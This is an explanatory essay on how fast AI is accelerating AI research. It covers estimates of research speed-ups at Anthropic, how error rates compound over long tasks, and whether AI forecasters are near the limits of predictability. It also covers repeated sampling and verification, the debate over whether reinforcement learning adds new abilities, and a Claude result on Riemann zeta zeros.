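Laboratory work often falls below the first row. If a biologist plans for three days and then grows cells for seven, instant planning makes the project only 1.4 times faster. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much research may depend on inputs other than researchers, such as equipment and laboratory facilities. AI researchers also have to wait for training runs. A team that thinks for 20 days and then trains a model for 60 could save at most a quarter of its time by thinking faster.

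The formula assumes, however, that a faster researcher would carry out the same project. A researcher who thinks much faster can use extra thinking to reduce the waiting, for instance by noticing that earlier results already answer a question, or by designing one experiment to replace two. Suppose that in the 100-day project, ten times as much thinking halved the waiting. At 1,000 times human speed, the 900 days of thinking would take 0.9 days, and the waiting would take five. The project would then go about seventeen times faster, well above the formula's ceiling of ten.

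Thinking can replace waiting for real-world results more often in some fields than in others. A chess program can examine future positions without moving a piece because the rules specify exactly what each move does. Drug trials are still necessary because nobody understands the human body well enough to reliably predict a drug's effects without them.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined how rigid this ceiling is in AI research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to its shared code base as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding and that AI sped up only their coding.

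If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, the formula above would apply. Even instant coding would free only the half of the day spent coding, so researchers could do twice as much of everything and could use only twice as much code. Because they were producing eight times as much, Kwa concluded that other work could not be a strict bottleneck.

In a more flexible model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, extra code keeps adding value, but each addition adds less. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research (√8). The fixed-proportions formula gives only 1.8 times as much when coding is eight times faster.

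This reasoning relies on lines of code, which are a poor measure of useful work. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to around two. Some of the remaining increase may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring one's own experiments. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for researchers at Anthropic, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

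### Measurements inside AI companies

AI speeds up individual researchers more than it speeds up AI progress as a whole. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. Under the speed-up formula, these estimates imply that engineering accounted for roughly a third of what determines the pace of progress.

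A later measurement was much higher. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

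Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far progress on them carries over to messier work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

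In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what such a doubling would require of the researchers. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra takes two to three times as a range.
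2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from the computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of that figure, which gives four to nine.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten.

Cotra compares this with putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring more people would not have the same effect, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one. Anthropic staff informally reported working about twelve times faster, but such reports are weak evidence. As Kwa notes, METR found in 2025 that programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

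The second step is incomplete if Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, since researchers with more ideas need more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI quadruples labour and computing power for experiments stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times faster. If computing power also quadruples, progress is four times faster. After accounting for the extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates AI's share of the acceleration at less than half.

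METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about computing power for experiments, so METR's conclusion does not answer it. The narrower question left for Anthropic's own records is how much the company's computing power for experiments grew over the year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a reader would most want to see. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Over the longer run, Genewein and colleagues expect frictions of some kind to slow such growth into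 an S-shaped curve, although nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

### Which research tasks agents can take over

Agents can speed up only the tasks they can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use agents. In October 2026, when agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 percent without help.

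*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of tasks like these, and agents finished 46 percent of them instantly. The researcher would finish the job 1.85 times as fast, because the other 54 percent would still take as long as before. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend time finding out which tasks the agents had failed. It could be larger if agents did part of the work on the tasks they did not finish, or did useful work that nobody had time for before.

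### The slow corporation

These measurements concern modest speed-ups, and it is hard to judge from them what a very large one would do. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland instead asked how much AI research would slow down if researchers were slower. They imagined three AI companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
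|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working fifty times as fast as a person. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by roughly as much in the opposite direction.

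SlowCorp would surely get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. If a downgrade of this size makes research ten times slower, an upgrade of similar size should make it about ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess is that research at AutomatedCorp would go 20 times faster. Anyone who expects little speedup there has to explain why slower staff would hurt research so much more than faster staff would help it.

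One possible explanation is that a week is so short that people would spend most of it getting started, while 50 years has no matching advantage over one year. Another is that the best few researchers matter most, and SlowCorp loses them while AutomatedCorp only gains more people like them. Labour and computing may also need to stay in balance. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps on the same land.

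Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the last explanation matters much, because AI research has kept advancing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold since 2012. But researchers may be short of experiments near the largest scale of the day, and the number of those need not have grown with total computing power. SlowCorp might also do better than it first seems, since a company that had always had slow staff would have organised its work around them.

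Greenblatt and Lifland reply with a thought experiment about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as the median human one. To these aliens, a human company would look much like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to argue that faster researchers would hardly help because labour and computing were already in balance, and people who make the same argument now have no obvious way to know that they are in a better position to judge.

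The argument is persuasive that working faster than humans do now would still help, but it gives much weaker support for the figure of 20, which rests on intuition. It also changes speed, staff numbers and ability all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of speed. Greenblatt's later model gives a rough estimate of that effect. With computing power held fixed, researchers who work fifty times faster would speed up software progress by a factor of 50^0.55, or about 8.6. If thinking and experiments had to stay in fixed proportion, with thinking taking 55 percent of the time, the same researchers would speed it up by a factor of only 2.2. An AI company could test which figure is closer by giving similar projects different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress.

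## Accuracy: how fewer errors open longer tasks, and where no one can do better

In 1873 William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, published π to 707 decimal places, which he had calculated by hand. The last 180 were wrong, and nobody noticed for seventy years.

Shanks used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), where arctan(*x*) = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − *x*⁷/7 + …

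Reaching 707 places takes about 500 terms of the first sum and 150 of the second, and every term requires a division carried to the last place. American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* quotes a passage in which Shanks wrote that the work would add little to his fame as a mathematician, "though it might as a Computer", which then meant a person who calculates.

According to MacTutor's *William Shanks*, Shanks left out two terms, which made his value of π wrong from the 528th place onwards. Someone had independently checked an earlier version, but only to 500 places. In 1944 D. F. Ferguson of the Royal Naval College calculated π with a different formula and got a different digit at the 528th place. The mismatch did not show who had made the mistake, so Ferguson rechecked his own work first. When the disagreement remained, he traced it to Shanks's missing terms.

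### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a worker gets each one right with probability *p*, and nobody corrects mistakes. The task succeeds only if every step is right. If a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all *n* right is *p*ⁿ.

The table applies this to 500 steps, roughly the number of terms in Shanks's longer sum. The last column gives the task length at which a worker would succeed half the time.

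| Accuracy per step | Chance of 500 correct steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 |

The first and last workers' scores differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but on the 500-step task one nearly always fails and the other nearly always succeeds. A worker that makes a tenth as many errors can take on tasks ten times as long, so a modest improvement in accuracy can look like a new ability.

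### Catching mistakes

People who make a mistake once in a hundred steps still finish long calculations because they check their work. If they notice and fix nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of finishing 500 steps without an error rises from 0.7 to 61 percent. Catching 99 out of 100 mistakes raises it to 95 percent. A less accurate person can therefore often make up the difference by spending more time on checks or asking a colleague to help, so an advantage in accuracy is usually quantitative.

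How soon a mistake is noticed also matters. If the 99 percent worker could check only the final result, they would need about 152 attempts at the whole calculation on average to get it right, or about 76,000 steps. If they could spot each mistake immediately, they would repeat only the faulty steps and do about 505 in all, plus the checks.

A check is less useful if it is likely to repeat the original mistake. Ferguson's formula had different terms from Machin's, so he could not have left out the same two. But an AI model that rereads its own solution may accept a mistake for the same reason it made it.

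Uncorrected mistakes can also spread from one problem to the next. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 50 research problems in theoretical physics to several AI agents. One agent, running GLM 5.3 with web access, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the others. It solved 21 of the 50 problems. The same model without web access solved 26, and the linked problems accounted for most of the difference.

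### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It records how long each task takes people, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 percent time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For 80 percent success, the horizon was about 70 minutes.

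That difference is larger than the formula above predicts. If uncorrected mistakes came at a constant rate, the 50 percent horizon would be about three times as long as the 80 percent horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). It was ten times as long for Opus 4.6, and between five and six times as long for two slightly older models. The estimates are rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon, but they suggest that a constant rate of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap. Some short tasks probably contain something the model cannot do, and some long ones consist of work that is easy for it.

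METR was already trying to measure longer tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, which under the simple formula would require uncorrected errors per step to fall by a factor of ten each year.

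Agents did much worse at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes how Epoch AI's Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

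Part of this gap may exist because some mistakes are harder to notice. When a program crashes, an agent can read the error message, change the code and run it again. An agent that plans research on an uninteresting question gets no error message. In training, too, developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they have no such test for a good research question.

### More accurate than the answer key

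AI agents are now extremely accurate at physics calculations, which have definite answers. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished problems that a leading expert could solve in about a day or less. Many were variations on published calculations. One asked for the four-dimensional version of a black hole problem that physicists had already solved in five dimensions. To solve it, an agent had to find the right paper, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them numerically. The organisers converted symbolic answers into numbers, which made the answers hard to guess and allowed automatic grading.

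With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for about $2.30 per problem. Without the web it got 46, and wrongly rejected two problems as unsolvable. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so another run might give a slightly different score. The problem it missed even with the web asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

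Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Mistakes in an answer key limit how high an accurate system can score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on five. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95, while one that matches the key, including its mistakes, scores 100. The test then ranks the less accurate system first, and developers who train a model to match the key teach it those mistakes.

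Once systems are about as accurate as the answer key, a disagreement could be either one's error, so it is a reason to recheck both, as Ferguson did with his own digits and Shanks's. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise a system's score and never lower it, because nobody looks at questions where the system and the key give the same wrong answer. This matters less in *TheoPhysEval* than in a multiple-choice test, since two independent calculations are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance. They could still do so if both relied on the same faulty formula from a published paper.

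The experts recognised their errors when they looked again, so they could have found them earlier with more checking. Astra's advantage in accuracy was therefore quantitative. Its breadth is harder to match, because the problems came from so many specialities that Chandra and colleagues doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They also note that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting.

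### Errors that nobody can remove

A careful enough worker can always get a calculation right, but even the best forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens. The *irreducible error* is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, because the outcome is partly random or depends on something nobody has measured.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a forecaster gives it probability *f*. The expected score is:

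0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*² = 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part, 0.21. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and one who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster.

An advantage this small is also hard to detect. The forecaster who said 0.6 gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. A tournament with 50 questions would often rank the less accurate forecaster first.

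The irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Imagine a large group of events, 70 percent of which happen. A forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each one a probability of 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average. Suppose half of the events have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.45. A forecaster who could tell which were which would score about 0.15. Some of the error that looked irreducible to the first forecaster was due to ignorance, but you couldn't tell that from their record, because 70 percent of the events they called 70 percent likely did happen.

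But more information cannot always help. The economics blog Noahpinion gives the example of chaotic systems, in which a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting the future. Better reasoning does little to reduce this error without better measurements.

### Are expert forecasters already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that people are already close to the irreducible error in many real tasks. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They expected human limitations to matter this much in few other real-world tasks. Their claim is narrower and easier to test than the AI researcher François Chollet's suggestion that intelligence itself has an upper bound.

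They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

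By mid-2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depended on statistical extrapolation.

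Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), which covers results from the spring, reports a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on the market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI. In a later reply, *Not So Fast*, the company objects that some of these questions need little judgement about world events, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection is relevant to a prediction about geopolitics.

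Another criticism is that the forecasters had seen market prices. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices. None demonstrably beat the price, and 442 did worse. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price, without adding insight.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores for a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference was far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places but only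 six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now considers them close to human performance. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the live results support his new view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has matched people without clearly surpassing them. But the results would look the same if AI were passing through the human level and going on to become much better. If people are close to the limit, the bots' scores should now level off. They improved by only one point between spring and summer 2026, but a change that small could be chance.

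In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander expects, with about 70 percent confidence, that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets only 3 to 6 percent more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting American football games and film revenues. The small gap might mean that little more was predictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. Markets improved on the Brier score of blind guessing by 0.04 on the sports questions, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

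Alexander also tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. On his scale, an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and someone who always knows the outcome 100. He used three analogies to estimate the best possible AI's score and got 56, 65 and 85. The highest comes from chess, where he estimates that the best players are at least three pawns short of perfect play. If a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that does happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 percent.

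As Alexander makes clear, these figures are guesses based on an analogy with chess, and the analogy may not hold. Still, they show that an AI could forecast far better than the best people and often be wrong. An AI with a score of 85 would be a remarkable forecaster but would be far from certain about most close elections.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) put more weight on a different limit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own experiment, in which leading agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected.

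Forecasting has features of both sides of that divide. It requires judgement about messy situations, but events eventually settle each question, so developers can measure a system's mistakes and train it to make fewer. If AI forecasters stop improving near the human level despite this feedback, irreducible error will be a more likely explanation than it is for poor research papers, because the quality of papers is much harder to score.

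Even when AI forecasters are only as accurate as humans, they are much faster and cheaper. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7 percent chance, citing 212 sources. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Alexander estimated that hiring a team of superforecasters to research such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

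## Data coverage, memory and many copies

FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources in a forecast that took five minutes. A person would need days to read the same sources, and would have forgotten much of the first by the time they finished the last. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
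|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once |
| Working memory and memorization | Memorizing large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a larger or more efficient computer |
| Lossless replication | Copying a system along with everything it has learned |
| Sharing of experience | Passing what one copy learns directly to the others |

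To pass on a skill, a surgeon has to explain and demonstrate it, and the student then needs years of practice. Identical copies of a model can instead share the changes that training makes to their weights.

Copies should also become much cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

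### More fields than any person knows

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents as having broader knowledge than any person. A large enough group of specialists could match this breadth, so it is a quantitative advantage under the "more colleagues" comparison. But a group has more trouble using its knowledge when a problem needs ideas from several fields at once, because the right people have to meet and recognise what the others need.

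Suppose there are 100 fields with one expert in each. The experts form 4,950 pairs. If every pair talks for an hour, and 50 pairs talk at the same time, they need 99 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. To look for ideas that combine three fields, every group of three would need to talk, which makes 161,700 conversations. With 33 groups talking at once, that would take 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work.

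A model with knowledge of all the relevant fields can combine that knowledge without meetings between specialists. It may still miss a connection, since having two facts in its weights doesn't guarantee that it will use them together.

### More material in view

A language model has two kinds of memory. Its weights hold what it learned in training, while its *context window* holds the text it is working on, including its instructions, any documents and its own notes. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 700,000 words, more than *War and Peace*, and any of them can influence the next word the model writes. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they take notes and reread.

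Large projects don't fit even in a context window of this size. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, by the journalist Han (2026), describes FormaTheoria, a Chinese AI system that translates mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Its network contained 30,298 mathematical statements and 186,187 links between them, and the system had to compress its working information hundreds of times. It also kept a map of the proof and a record of failed approaches so that it would not repeat them. People manage long projects in much the same way, so this advantage is also mostly quantitative.

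A small memory may even have benefits. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Neil Lawrence that people had to develop deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models, and so may not form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of people's abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

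### A thousand tries at the same problem

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. So:

chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
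| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With enough tries, a model can have a near-certain chance of solving a problem at least once, even if each try almost always fails. More tries don't help if the model has no chance of solving it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of them with one try and 56 percent with 250. Some bugs were easy for the model and others were nearly or completely out of its reach. If it had had a 15.9 percent chance on every bug, it would have fixed practically all of them in 250 tries.

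*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. A small model solved the average problem 27 percent of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten tries at each should have solved 96 percent of them. Ten tries solved only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A model from another company failed on mostly the same problems. This limits what extra copies of a model can add, because they all have the same blind spots, unlike people, who have had different teachers and read different books.

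However, copies that share their results can do better than the formula predicts. If a key is hidden in one of a thousand boxes, a thousand searchers who each open one box at random will find it 63 percent of the time, because many of them open the same boxes. If they keep a shared list of opened boxes, they always find it.

### Recognising the right answer

A thousand tries are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Iyengar gives an example in which at least one of a model's answers was right for 98 percent of problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43 percent.

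How good does a checker have to be? Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share *f* of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. With enough tries, the submitted answer is right with probability:

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one answer in a thousand is right and the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, each right answer comes with about ten wrong ones that also pass. The system submits a right answer only 9 percent of the time, and more tries do not raise that rate. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a million, the rate is 99.9 percent.

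The rarer the right answers are, the stricter the checker has to be. Using several AI judges may not make the check strict enough, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Iyengar's tests, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Repeated attempts therefore work best in areas such as programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test the result.

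### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers can also make rare successes more common by training the model further. In *reinforcement learning* with automatic checks, a model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

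Researchers usually compare the model before and after training on *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries. If the original model catches up when both get many tries, training has probably not added new solutions.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on a single try, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the original model solved about 9 percent more within 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models favor approaches that already worked and use rarer ones less.

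*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) criticizes pass@k for also counting correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. When its test also required correct reasoning, training helped at every number of tries. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the original model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

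Several papers from 2026 support the view that training mainly improves reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model's standard answer got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training mainly made rarely recalled facts much easier to retrieve, rather than adding new ones. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training lowered the share of problems solved within 64 tries from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

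Other papers found gains from training that remained even after many tries. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write precise descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 tries, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two tries than its starting model did with sixteen. This is weaker evidence, because sixteen tries are too few to distinguish problems a model rarely solves from problems it can't solve. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per try would fail all sixteen tries 85 percent of the time.

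In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right about different tasks. They trained an agent to answer questions by searching a set of texts. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the agent solved 81 of 100 within 64 tries, compared with 77 before training. On mathematics problems, it solved 84 both before and after training. The four-question difference is small, and the training included no mathematics, so the unchanged mathematics score is weak evidence about what mathematical training would do.

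*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may have trouble with the hardest problems. Common methods compare each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore first trained models on a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

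Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries, so *p* is almost never exactly zero. If training raises a model's chance of success from one in a trillion to one in ten, it has technically only made a rare success common, but in practice the model can do something new, because nobody could have run a trillion tries.

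### 650 failed ideas about prime numbers

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude made progress on a problem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the inputs for which it equals zero, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all the zeros that matter for the primes are on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

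Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. This was limited evidence against further attempts, because if one idea in a thousand would have worked, 650 independent ideas would still all have failed about half the time.

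Sumner asked Claude to try again. This time it coordinated about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 looked for new ideas without success. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The agents also ran thousands of numerical checks on known zeros, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch.

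The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, which would take a person about nine months of full-time work to read at a normal speed. Sumner's input was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped because Claude had initially doubted that it could make meaningful progress. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof afterwards, and Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could check.

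Breadth also mattered. Anthropic reports that the proof combines a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000 with more recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Mathematicians had access to all of this work, but knowing which results to combine, and how, can be the hard part. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

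Maynard saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The August result is probably best described as a quantitative advantage, because its ingredients had already been published and mathematicians could follow the argument. But nobody gave a group of number theorists the same task and comparable time, so we can only guess whether they would have found it.

### Proofs too long for people to formalise

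Agents working in parallel have also done a great deal of work formalising theorems that people had already proved. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, can check every step. The rewrite has to include the steps that human proofs skip because experts find them obvious.

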